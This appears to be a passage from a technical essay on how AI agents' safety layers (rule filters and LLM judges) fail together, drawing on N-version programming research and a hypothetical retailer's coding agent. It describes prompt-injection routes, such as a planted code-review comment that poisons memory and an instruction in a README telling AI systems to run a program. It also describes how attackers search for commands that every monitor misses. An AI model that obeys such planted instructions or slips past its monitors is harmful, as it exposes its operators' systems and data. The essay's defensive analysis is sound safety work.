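# Why components that an AI system already trusts may fail as a safety layer

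## What it means for an AI system to trust one of its components

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads a request, chooses a step, runs a command or queries a database, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task. In practice, an agent has other parts besides the model. Written instructions set its task and limits, a memory store keeps notes between sessions, and other agents may send it work. Many agents also have a safety layer, a component meant to stop harmful actions or outputs that the rest of the system would let through.

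In computer security, a trusted component is one whose output the system acts on without an independent check, so its failure can break the system's safety. An AI agent treats much of what its components produce this way. A component is trustworthy only if evidence shows that it deserves this reliance, but a system can trust a component even when nobody has any evidence about it.

Everyday usage blurs the difference between trust and trustworthiness. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, defines trust as a psychological state in which one intends to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another. It defines trustworthiness as the extent to which an entity has the characteristics that merit trust. The security sense of "trusted" doesn't require a psychological state. If a program deletes files whenever a certain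 text file contains the word "delete", the program trusts that text file, regardless of how its programmers feel about it.

### A coding agent and the parts around it

A retailer might use a coding agent to maintain its ordering software. The agent can edit the code, run shell commands, and read and change the live database of customers and orders. A second language model, the planning agent, turns staff requests into steps for the coding agent to carry out. A memory store holds notes from earlier sessions, such as which database tables are still in use, and the software that runs the coding agent adds relevant notes to its input.

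Two safety layers check each command the agent proposes before it reaches the database. The first, the rule layer, compares the command's text with fixed patterns and uses no language model. One of its rules blocks any command that drops a table. The second, the judge, is a language model that reads the command together with the task and returns a verdict. Nobody at the retailer looks at a command before it runs.

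Yang (2026) observes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that an agent with access to tools can delete a production database in a single call. The safety layers Yang measured look much like the retailer's. The rule layer has 174 rules, each a pattern matched against the text of the proposed action. Both the rule layer and the judges return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review, which passes the action to a person.

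A failure mode is a particular way a component can go wrong. The judge might allow a deletion described as tidying up, block a harmless query, or return nothing because the service behind it is down. The failures that matter for safety are the harmful actions that get through, and a layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop. Of 560 actions that a gate should have blocked, Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%.

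With both layers in place, the important measure is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer fails to stop. If the two layers missed cases independently, the joint rate would be the product of their individual miss rates, 0.134 × 0.105, or about 1.4%. The pair missed 7 of the 560 cases, about 1.3%. Shared causes of failure can push the joint rate far above the product. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several components fail on the same occasion and in the same way, usually from a shared cause.

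Even a miss rate depends on how "review" verdicts are counted. One of Yang's judges answered "review" on 47 of the 560 cases. That verdict is a catch if a person will look at the action, but may be worth nothing otherwise. The percentages above count it as a catch, so they would overstate how well the layers work at the retailer, where nobody is waiting to review actions.

### The trusted computing base

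A computer system's trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that have to work for the whole system to be safe. The United States Department of Defense (1985) built its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, around this idea. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives an example of how small a TCB can be. Deciding whether to grant access can require searching databases on distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check that the information found justifies the access. The TCB then contains only that algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the keys.

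Parts outside the TCB can still cause milder problems. Lampson and colleagues ask that the system be "fail-secure", which means that when an untrusted part fails, the system may refuse access it should have granted but does not grant access it should have refused. The retailer has to decide whether its software will be fail-secure when the judge is unavailable. An outage stops work if the software holds every command until a verdict arrives, but removes the protection if the software lets commands through in the meantime.

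Engineers keep the TCB small mainly so they can examine it. The Department of Defense repeats three requirements from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The mechanism that checks each access must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that engineers can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete. The more code the TCB contains, the harder it is to justify confidence that it meets these requirements under all circumstances.

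Some arithmetic also supports the preference. If safety needs every one of *n* parts to work, and each works with probability *p* independently of the others, then all of them work with probability *p*ⁿ. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies this to a chain of agents that are each 94.3% accurate. A chain of ten would be right throughout only about 56% of the time.

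Adding a safety layer may have a downside, even though a harmful command has to get past every layer. Security software is itself part of the trusted computing base (TCB), according to course slides from the University of Maryland. At the retailer, the judge could do little damage while an employee still approved each command. Once the retailer removed the employee because the judge was there, harmful commands that the judge missed could reach the database if they matched none of the rules' patterns.

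A language-model judge also does not fit the 1972 requirements well. The surrounding software can ensure that every command passes through the judge, but the text the judge reads may come from an attacker, and nobody can analyse the judge completely. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes an agent's trusted computing base as probabilistic, because the same prompt can yield different outputs and no one can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

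The Department of Defense had already warned of a similar problem in ordinary software. It said that when designers add enforcement to a system instead of building it in from the start, the trusted computing base (TCB) spreads over much of the system. Test results then become the best available evidence of trustworthiness, but the system is too complex to test exhaustively. The department assigned such systems to its lower security classes.

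Agent designers disagree about what belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB). In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) include the model's weights, the system prompt, the software that confines tools, the credential store and the index of private documents. But they treat the model's output as untrusted code that must be validated before it runs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* excludes language models. Its TCB consists of a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters and an audit log, so that an attacker who fully controls the planner would still have to pass deterministic checks.

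*Right to History* (2026) treats a kernel and its record of what agents do as trusted, and the agents, their tools and the network as untrusted. *Agent libOS* (2026), by contrast, includes the human operator in the trusted computing base (TCB) whenever the system accepts that operator's approval.

If an error by the planning agent can make the retailer lose its database, the agent is in the retailer's trusted computing base (TCB), wherever the architects drew the boundary on their diagram. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) makes a similar argument from the customer's side. It says that trust has to extend to every party that influences an agent, because the agent's behaviour depends on components from different suppliers, and that the customer has to verify which model, tools and peer agents took part.

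### How each part came to be trusted

Sometimes an engineer decides that the system prompt or the rule layer will have authority over what the agent does. Often nobody makes such a decision, and the software passes a component's output along by default. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, find this throughout current agent software. Agents identify themselves by names they choose, memory doesn't reliably record where an item came from, and outside text reaches the model without reliable mediation.

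One hypothetical example involves a team of agents that reviews and releases code. A stranger plants an instruction in a comment on a proposed change. The instruction reaches the reviewing agent's model, and the system saves the poisoned summary in memory. A deploying agent later retrieves that summary as trusted context and releases malicious code, even though no engineer chose to trust the stranger's comment.

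Third, a system may trust a component because it has been vetted. *Agent libOS* adds modules to its trusted computing base (TCB) after the host has accepted them, and trusts each registered provider of a resource only as far as its declared boundary requires. But vetting a tool's code does not vet the text that the tool returns. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a coding assistant that uses a correctly working tool to copy a project from the web, then reads a line in the project's introductory file telling AI systems to download and run a program.

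Lastly, people come to trust a component because it has worked so far. Martin and Mercer think this is risky with language models. Users may over-trust a model that is usually right, more than they would an obviously unreliable one, so they may miss a very damaging falsehood.

At the retailer these origins mix, sometimes within a single component.

| Component | Role at the retailer | How the retailer came to trust it |
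|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set the coding agent's task and limits | By design |
| Rule layer | Blocks commands that match fixed patterns | By design; engineers also vetted each rule |
| Judge | Gives a verdict on each command | By design, then by record, once its results persuaded the retailer to stop approving commands by hand |
| Memory store | Supplies notes from earlier sessions | By default |
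| Tools | Run commands and return results | By vetting for their code, by default for the text they return |
| Planning agent | Sends the coding agent its tasks | By default, then by record |
| Update channel | Delivers new versions of the models, rules and tools | By vetting of the supplier, then by default for each new version |

The update channel is easy to forget because no single task uses it, but it can replace several of the other components. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list it as the place where an attack on an agent's suppliers persists.

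### The case for relying on them

A person could approve each action instead of a trusted judge, but people are bad at this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" this caused, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode sends the agent's actions to a classifier, a judge in the sense above. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that several of the company's plans would use auto mode by default.

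Hightower (2026) reports in a newsletter on agent engineering that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's own study, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The website Hyrax gives the counts as 143 for people and 937 for the classifier, out of the same 1,053 commands. People blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

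A component inside the system also has information that an outside check lacks. A firewall in front of the retailer's database could detect only the deletion. The judge receives the task that led to it, the memory store may hold a note that the table is still in use, and the planning agent has the original request. Anthropic gives its classifier only part of this context. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial documentation site, the classifier receives the session without the agent's prose, which might persuade it to approve an action, and without tool results, the main route for planted instructions.

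Such a judge can be fast and use little compute. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes a quick filter that produces a single token and leans towards blocking, followed by a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic says the overhead is a small number of extra tokens per tool call.

The classifier blocks risky actions itself, so it doesn't depend on somebody reading an alert. The Decoder reports that Claude then looks for another way to do the task. According to BestHub, only 0.4% of 10,000 real requests triggered false alarms. This low rate also matters for safety, because many developers had turned off every check to avoid the old prompts.

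All these measurements come from the company that makes the product, and some are less favorable. BestHub reports miss rates of 17% on 52 over-eager actions, a small sample, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic itself does not offer auto mode for settings that require zero risk. Still, the comparison with a tired human reviewer is hard to dispute, so a critic of trusted components has to show more than that a judge sometimes errs.

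There are three objections to relying on a trusted component as a safety layer. First, the rule layer and the judge may both miss the same command, such as a routine-looking script whose last line empties the orders table. The second check would then add less protection than its own miss rate would lead one to expect. Second, an attacker who plants a false note in the memory store, or gains control of the planning agent or the update channel, can use the retailer's reliance on that part to reach the database. Third, a year of correct verdicts on everyday commands may be poor evidence of how the judge will rule on a command written to deceive it, or one that arrives halfway through a botched database migration.

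## How shared causes of failure reduce the value of a second check

People usually justify a second safety layer by multiplying miss rates. By that calculation, two layers that each miss 10% of harmful commands would together miss 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the product needs a correction wherever the layers don't fail independently. That correction can be many times larger than the product.

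Suppose the retailer collects every harmful command that its rule layer let through. The judge's failures are independent of the rule layer's only if the judge misses the same share of these commands as of harmful commands in general. If the harmful commands that get past the rule layer are mostly unusual, and the judge also does badly on unusual commands, it will miss a larger share of them.

Eslamimehr (2026) shows in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, that layers together can't have a higher miss rate than the best single layer, even if their failures aren't independent. This is because any command that every layer misses is one that the best layer misses. Two layers with 10% miss rates therefore miss at most 10% together. If they miss exactly 10%, the second layer stops nothing that the first lets through.

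The second layer can still add false alarms because, as Yang notes, any one layer can raise one for the whole stack. Two layers that each block 2% of harmless commands together block between 2% and 4% of them, so the retailer could end up with more interruptions and no more safety.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure how far two layers' misses coincide, give each layer a variable that equals 1 when it misses a command and 0 when it stops it. For a layer with miss rate p, this variable has variance p(1 − p). The covariance of two such variables is the joint miss rate minus the product of the two miss rates. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Rearranging these definitions gives an exact identity, which Eslamimehr states for two layers:

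joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss rates are 0.1, the square root equals 0.09. A correlation of 0.4 then gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%. The second check roughly halves the number of harmful commands that get through, whereas an independent check would have cut it by nine tenths.

Improving both layers doesn't remove the problem if the correlation stays the same.

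| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate at ρ = 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.41% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 401 |

If two layers have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the second layer misses a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the commands that the first one missed. As p shrinks, this share approaches ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, the second layer lets through at least 40% of what the first let through, however good the two layers are.

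When the layers have different miss rates, ρ can't reach 1, so a low value is easy to misread. According to Yang, if p₁ is no larger than p₂, ρ can't exceed √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For layers that miss 1% and 10%, this limit is about 0.30, and at that limit the weaker layer misses every command that the stronger one misses.

### Why hard inputs defeat both checks

A correlation coefficient measures how much the components' failures overlap without explaining why. A link between the components, such as copied code or a common supplier, may be the reason, but failures can also coincide without one.

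Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that take a majority vote among programs written by separate teams to the same specification. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how such programs fail together, since the chance of a joint failure probably varies with the input. So they used a function, θ(x), the probability that a randomly developed version fails on input x. This is also the share of all possible versions that would fail on x.

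At the retailer, x could be a harmful command, and the versions could be the judges that different suppliers might build for the same job. A command that plainly drops the orders table has a low θ because almost any judge would catch it. A long, routine-looking script whose last line empties the table has a higher θ.

The derivation is short. Pick one input x and draw two versions independently. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The next input is unknown, so the joint failure probability is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. By the definition of variance, this average is

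E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence, since E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee thought this was unlikely in most applications.

Suppose θ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 1%. An average version then fails on about 0.6% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of this, or about 0.000036. The true probability is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times higher.

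The two versions in this example exchange no information, and on any given input they fail independently. But a failure of the first version is evidence that the input is hard, because hard inputs account for 83% of its failures although they make up only 1% of inputs. Once the first version has failed, the chance that the second fails too rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the extreme case, where some conditions stop every pump and all other conditions stop none, a second pump adds no reliability.

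A low failure rate doesn't imply independence. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins, where tails counts as failure. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, the coins land tails together 26% of the time, against 25% under independence. They fail often, but the difference from independence is slight because their failure probabilities vary little compared with the average. Safety layers usually show the opposite pattern, with few failures overall and most of them caused by a small set of inputs.

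Adding more versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, each layer stops only half of the hard inputs that reach it. A joint miss rate below one in a million would take 14 layers, compared with three if the layers failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap for majority voting. They assumed that no input defeated more than 10% of versions and that an average version failed on two in 10,000 inputs. Getting below one failure in a billion then took 17 versions instead of five.

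Adding voters to a majority vote can also make the wrong answer more likely to win, which happens when more than half of all versions fail on an input. A retailer would face this problem if it took the majority verdict of many judges, but not if it let any single judge block a command.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs that suppliers might deliver. *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) points out that one pair may have no failures in common, while in another every failure of one version may coincide with a failure of the other. The retailer would therefore have to test the pair it has. Language models can also return different verdicts on the same input, but this doesn't make their failures independent, because the same variance term appears in Littlewood's version of the model, where a component fails with some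 probability in a given environment.

Under the model, two judges may also miss the same commands either because they share a defect or because the commands are hard, so an overlap alone does not establish a shared defect. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes most of the association between the safeguards it measured to the difficulty of individual cases.

### When different methods make joint failure rarer

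Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team develops its version in the same way, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the probability that both versions fail is

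E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently.

In the earlier example, both versions failed half the time on the same 1% of inputs. Suppose instead that method B fails half the time on a different 1% and with probability 0.001 everywhere else. Each version is as reliable as before, but the joint failure probability falls from 0.0025 to about 0.000011, less than a third of the prediction from independence. It would be zero if, on every input, at least one of the methods never failed.

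Mixing methods has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] can't exceed the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. So if a designer has no reason to prefer two A components to two B components, a mixed pair will do at least as well on average. Littlewood illustrates this with invented data on two types of hardware component. He estimates a failure probability of 0.0906 for a pair of A components, 0.0756 for a pair of B components and 0.0656 for a mixed pair. The mixed pair is the most reliable, but its failure probability would be only 0.0288 if the two components failed independently.

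The argument fails when the designer knows that one type is much better than the other. Negatively correlated failures are possible in the model, but Littlewood thinks they may be very rare in practice, so a designer who claims them for a particular pair needs measurements of that pair.

Both models also assume that the teams work in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini consider what happens when something affects both developments, such as a correction to the specification or a common set of test cases. The versions may then fail dependently even on a single, fixed input.

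For example, two suppliers might build judges from the same written policy. Suppose each judge would miss a certain command 10% of the time if the policy is clear and 70% of the time if it is misleading. If the policy is equally likely to be clear or misleading, each judge misses the command 40% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss it 16% of the time. But if the policy is their only shared cause of failure, both miss it 1% of the time when the policy is clear and 49% when it is misleading, which averages to 25%.

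The suppliers may still have good reason to talk to each other. Correcting an error in the policy could increase the correlation between the judges and still lower their joint miss rate, because each judge would miss less. Salako and Strigini mention the Boeing 777, whose designers decided against diverse application software because they thought strict isolation would impede communication within the development team. Salako and Strigini reply that designers can choose intermediate degrees of isolation, and that a common influence can even make failures less alike, for instance when a manager requires two teams to use different algorithms.

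### One cause that disables every layer

Hard inputs make failures overlap gradually, as more and more versions fail on them. Other causes affect every layer at once. For example, two judges might depend on the same model provider, and an outage there would stop both from returning verdicts. If the retailer's software lets commands through when no verdict arrives, they would then go through without a check from either judge.

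Reliability engineers often summarise shared causes of failure with a beta factor. Littlewood defines β as the probability that, if one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. Suppose that two judges each miss 10% of harmful commands and that β is 0.2. Common causes then make both judges miss the same 2% of harmful commands. Each judge misses another 8% separately. If those misses are independent, they add 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, to the joint miss rate. The total is about 2.6%, compared with 1% if all the misses were independent.

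Beta factors of this size are realistic for hardware. Littlewood reports that some data exist for values between 0.07 and 0.4. His example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each must fail on less than 0.5%.

β may not stay constant as the components improve, which is a weakness of the method. Suppose that the retailer's suppliers halve each judge's miss rate to 5%, but fix only the misses that the judges don't share. If β stayed at 0.2, the joint miss rate would be about 1.2%. But the common causes would still produce joint misses on 2% of commands, so β would rise to 0.4 and the joint rate would be about 2.1%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether β behaves this way.

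Eslamimehr avoids the assumption by giving the common cause its own probability, γ. When it occurs, every layer may fail. When it doesn't, the layers fail independently with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. The joint miss rate is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × (ε₁ × ε₂ × …)

If γ is 0.5% and each layer misses 10%, the bound is about 1.5% for two layers, 0.6% for three, and 0.51% for four. Adding more layers can't bring it below 0.5%. So if the retailer needs to certify a joint miss rate of 0.1%, improving its existing judges won't be enough. It has to make the common cause rarer, for instance by using judges from different vendors with different training data.

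The bound limits what one can prove from these assumptions, and the true joint miss rate may be lower. If the hard inputs in the Eckhardt and Lee example are the common cause, γ is 0.01 because they make up 1% of all inputs, and the bound for two versions is about 1%. The true joint miss rate was 0.25%, because each version still succeeds on half of the hard inputs. More versions would bring that rate closer to zero.

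It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake of counting only outages in γ and assuming that the layers fail independently the rest of the time. Inputs would still vary in difficulty, so the joint miss rate could be well above the calculated bound. Eslamimehr suggests estimating γ and the correlations between layers from simulated attacks and from exercises in which conditions change.

### Whether probability applies to an attacker

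All these calculations rest on an operational profile, the probabilities with which different inputs reach a component in use. Someone trying to destroy the retailer's database would choose commands deliberately rather than draw them at random from this profile. Some security specialists therefore conclude that probability has no place in security.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, compare this view with an older one about software. Engineers used to call software failures "systematic" because a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. Many took this to mean that probability did not apply. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, argue that failures are still unpredictable to someone watching the program in use, even though the fault is deterministic, because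 nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or which of them the program will get wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini think the same holds for attacks. An attacker has a plan but doesn't fully know the system. The owner may know the system better but doesn't know what the attacker will do or when the next new kind of intrusion will succeed. The probabilities often concern one-time events, so they express someone's degree of belief and can't come from counting repetitions.

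They also admit that deliberate attacks differ from accidents. Their claim covers only novel intrusions, because once intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of records, but statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. They still argue for using probability, because people already judge systems "sufficiently secure" and an explicit model lets others examine the assumptions behind that judgement.

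The harder objection is that an attacker searches for the weakness that the layers share. In the earlier example, now with harmful commands as the inputs, two judges each miss half of the hardest 1%. On the ordinary mix of commands, the pair misses 0.25%. An attacker who learns which commands are hard and sends only those gets past both judges 25% of the time, a hundred times as often. The judges' failures on these commands are independent (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), but that gives the retailer little protection because each judge misses half of them.

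Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a particular pair of judges both miss 0.25% of the commands an attacker might try, an attacker who tries 1,000 different commands has about a 92% chance of finding one that both miss. If the judges failed independently, they would both miss only 0.0036% of commands, and the chance would be about 3.5%. A command that gets past both judges may then keep working until someone changes one of them.

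The objection rules out using a single average figure, but how long the search takes is still uncertain, because it depends on what the attacker knows, how many attempts the system allows and which weaknesses the layers share. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct requests for web addresses and back one another up. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But if all the servers have the same defect, an attacker who uses it to break into one can enter the other 12 with little extra work.

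The second half of their paper applies this reasoning to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. As in Littlewood and Miller's model, the probability that two detectors both miss the next attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their miss probabilities across attacks. The two detectors with the best individual results may therefore not be the best pair to buy. Since nobody can know a detector's miss probability for every possible attack, Littlewood and Strigini divide attacks into types and estimate a miss rate for each type.

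Within a type of attack, a designer can multiply the two detectors' miss rates if the detectors fail independently on any given attack and at least one of them is equally likely to miss every attack of that type. If the designer can't justify these conditions, the smaller miss rate is still an upper limit on how often both detectors miss. The table below applies this method to the retailer's two safety layers, using invented numbers.

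| Type of harmful command | Rule layer misses | Judge misses | Both miss, by multiplication | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded so that no fixed pattern matches | 60% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Plain text with a false justification | 5% | 40% | 2% | 5% |
| Equal numbers of each | 32.5% | 25% | 4% | 7.5% |

Multiplying the overall average miss rates, 32.5% and 25%, gives about 8.1%. The true joint rate is about half that because each layer is strong where the other is weak. Replacing the rule layer with a second judge that had the same miss rates as the first would raise the joint rate to 8.5%, even though the judge has a lower average miss rate than the rule layer.

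Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks, so the bottom row is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The retailer can use the worst of the separate rows instead. An attacker who used only encoded commands would get past both layers 6% of the time by the multiplied figure, and at most 10% of the time if the miss rates for that type are right.

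But an attacker can search within a type as well. Both layers may always miss one unusual encoding of a command, for example, and a miss rate averaged over all encoded commands would hide this. Finer types reduce the danger, but each one needs its own tests, and no list can include types of attack that no one has thought of yet. A change in the inputs can matter even without an attacker. Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection that its rules had not been written to cover. Yang's tests also included no attacker who adapted to the layers, and Yang warns that even nearly independent failures in those tests would not protect a system against an attack aimed at the cases that every layer misses.

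## Evidence that separately built programs and language models err together

Probability theory can show how much shared failures matter, but only experiments can show how often separately built components fail together. Engineers ran the first such experiments on N-version programming, the method that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. In this method, several versions of a program are written separately, and a voter passes on the majority answer. Related schemes were already in service by the mid-1980s. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs to control signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

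### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each version because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared.

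The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was correct on 99.03%. Yet 1,255 tests caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those tests caused eight to fail.

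If each program had failed independently at its measured rate, more than one would have failed on roughly 127 tests, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson found that the observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected count, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Geographic distance between the programmers did little to prevent joint failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

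Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. This fault caused each of the four programs to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused more than one to fail on the same test only eight times. In another shared fault, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot about 180 degrees. As a result, one version failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of which the first version also failed. Counting the bugs that two programs share is therefore a poor way to estimate how often they will fail together.

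### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment in print. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, but Knight and Leveson chose the quotations and were writing to rebut them.

The critics mostly objected to the method. Students had worked alone on a class project with no required standards, a short specification and too few acceptance tests. The critics conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own experiment, teams at UCLA wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

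Knight and Leveson reply that critics shouldn't count only identical faults, because a voter compares the programs' outputs. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested for independence using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs and also rejected it.

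They also defend the quality of the programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. That rate was lower than in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Experience did not seem to prevent failures either. A participant who had worked as a programmer for more than ten years wrote a program that failed on the same tests as the program of a student with no professional experience.

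The reply is convincing on the narrow claim that these 27 programs did not fail independently, and the NASA result supports that claim better than any argument about method could. The critics' conjecture about a stricter process remained open, because nobody had yet given the same task to teams working under two different processes and compared the overlap in their faults. The UCLA figures contain one hint against it. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical to each other, and this was a much higher share of identical faults than among the 82 found earlier. Five faults are very few, but ordinary testing may remove the distinct faults and leave the shared ones.

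Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work, but they warned against relying on it for extreme reliability when the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently.

### The same specification given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They tested 69 combinations of five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models and three programming languages. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination wrote one program from the original specification, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

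Of these 48, 27 made no errors in a million tests. Still, at least two programs failed on 429 of the tests. If the programs failed independently, the expected number would be 115.36. This comparison understates the overlap, because one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, about 30 joint failures would be expected, but at least 419 occurred.

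Changing the programming language made almost no difference. The Python, Rust and Pascal groups each had 419 tests on which programs failed together. All of these tests are among the 429, so the three groups must have failed on nearly the same inputs.

Most of the failures came from a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from several agents and in all three languages. Only the Codex programs had no failures.

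A smaller group of failures arose because the specification is ambiguous about which of two angles a program should measure. The choice matters only in borderline cases, where rounding makes the two readings give different results. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured a different angle from the reference program, so some of their "failures" are differences of interpretation.

Using a different agent product helped a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same product and 55% of pairs from different products.

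### What majority voting gained

Voting still improved reliability in both experiments. Knight and Leveson report that a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected improvement would have been more than 600 times.

Ron and colleagues examined all 17,296 possible groups of three. The mean number of failures per million tests fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a majority vote. Sixty-eight percent of the groups (11,844) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst case improved most, from 10,469 failures to 419. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice even though the failures are correlated. An agent also costs far less than another team of programmers.

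The number of failure-free groups overstates how much voting helped. In 10,296 of them, at least two of the three programs never failed, so the vote would have been right whatever the third program did. The other 7,000 groups, in which at least two programs failed at some point, are a better test, and the vote never failed in 1,548 of them (22%). Much of the fall in the mean also comes from one program, whose 10,469 failures made up 56% of all failures by individual programs. Two correct programs can always outvote it.

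Voting therefore protected well against a program that erred alone, but badly against a mistake that many programs shared. The first protection is still valuable because a buyer rarely knows in advance which program will err alone.

### Measuring agreement on wrong answers

An agent's judge gives a verdict rather than writing a program, so the overlap between language models' answers also matters. This overlap is harder to measure because accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right or both will be wrong on 82% of the questions.

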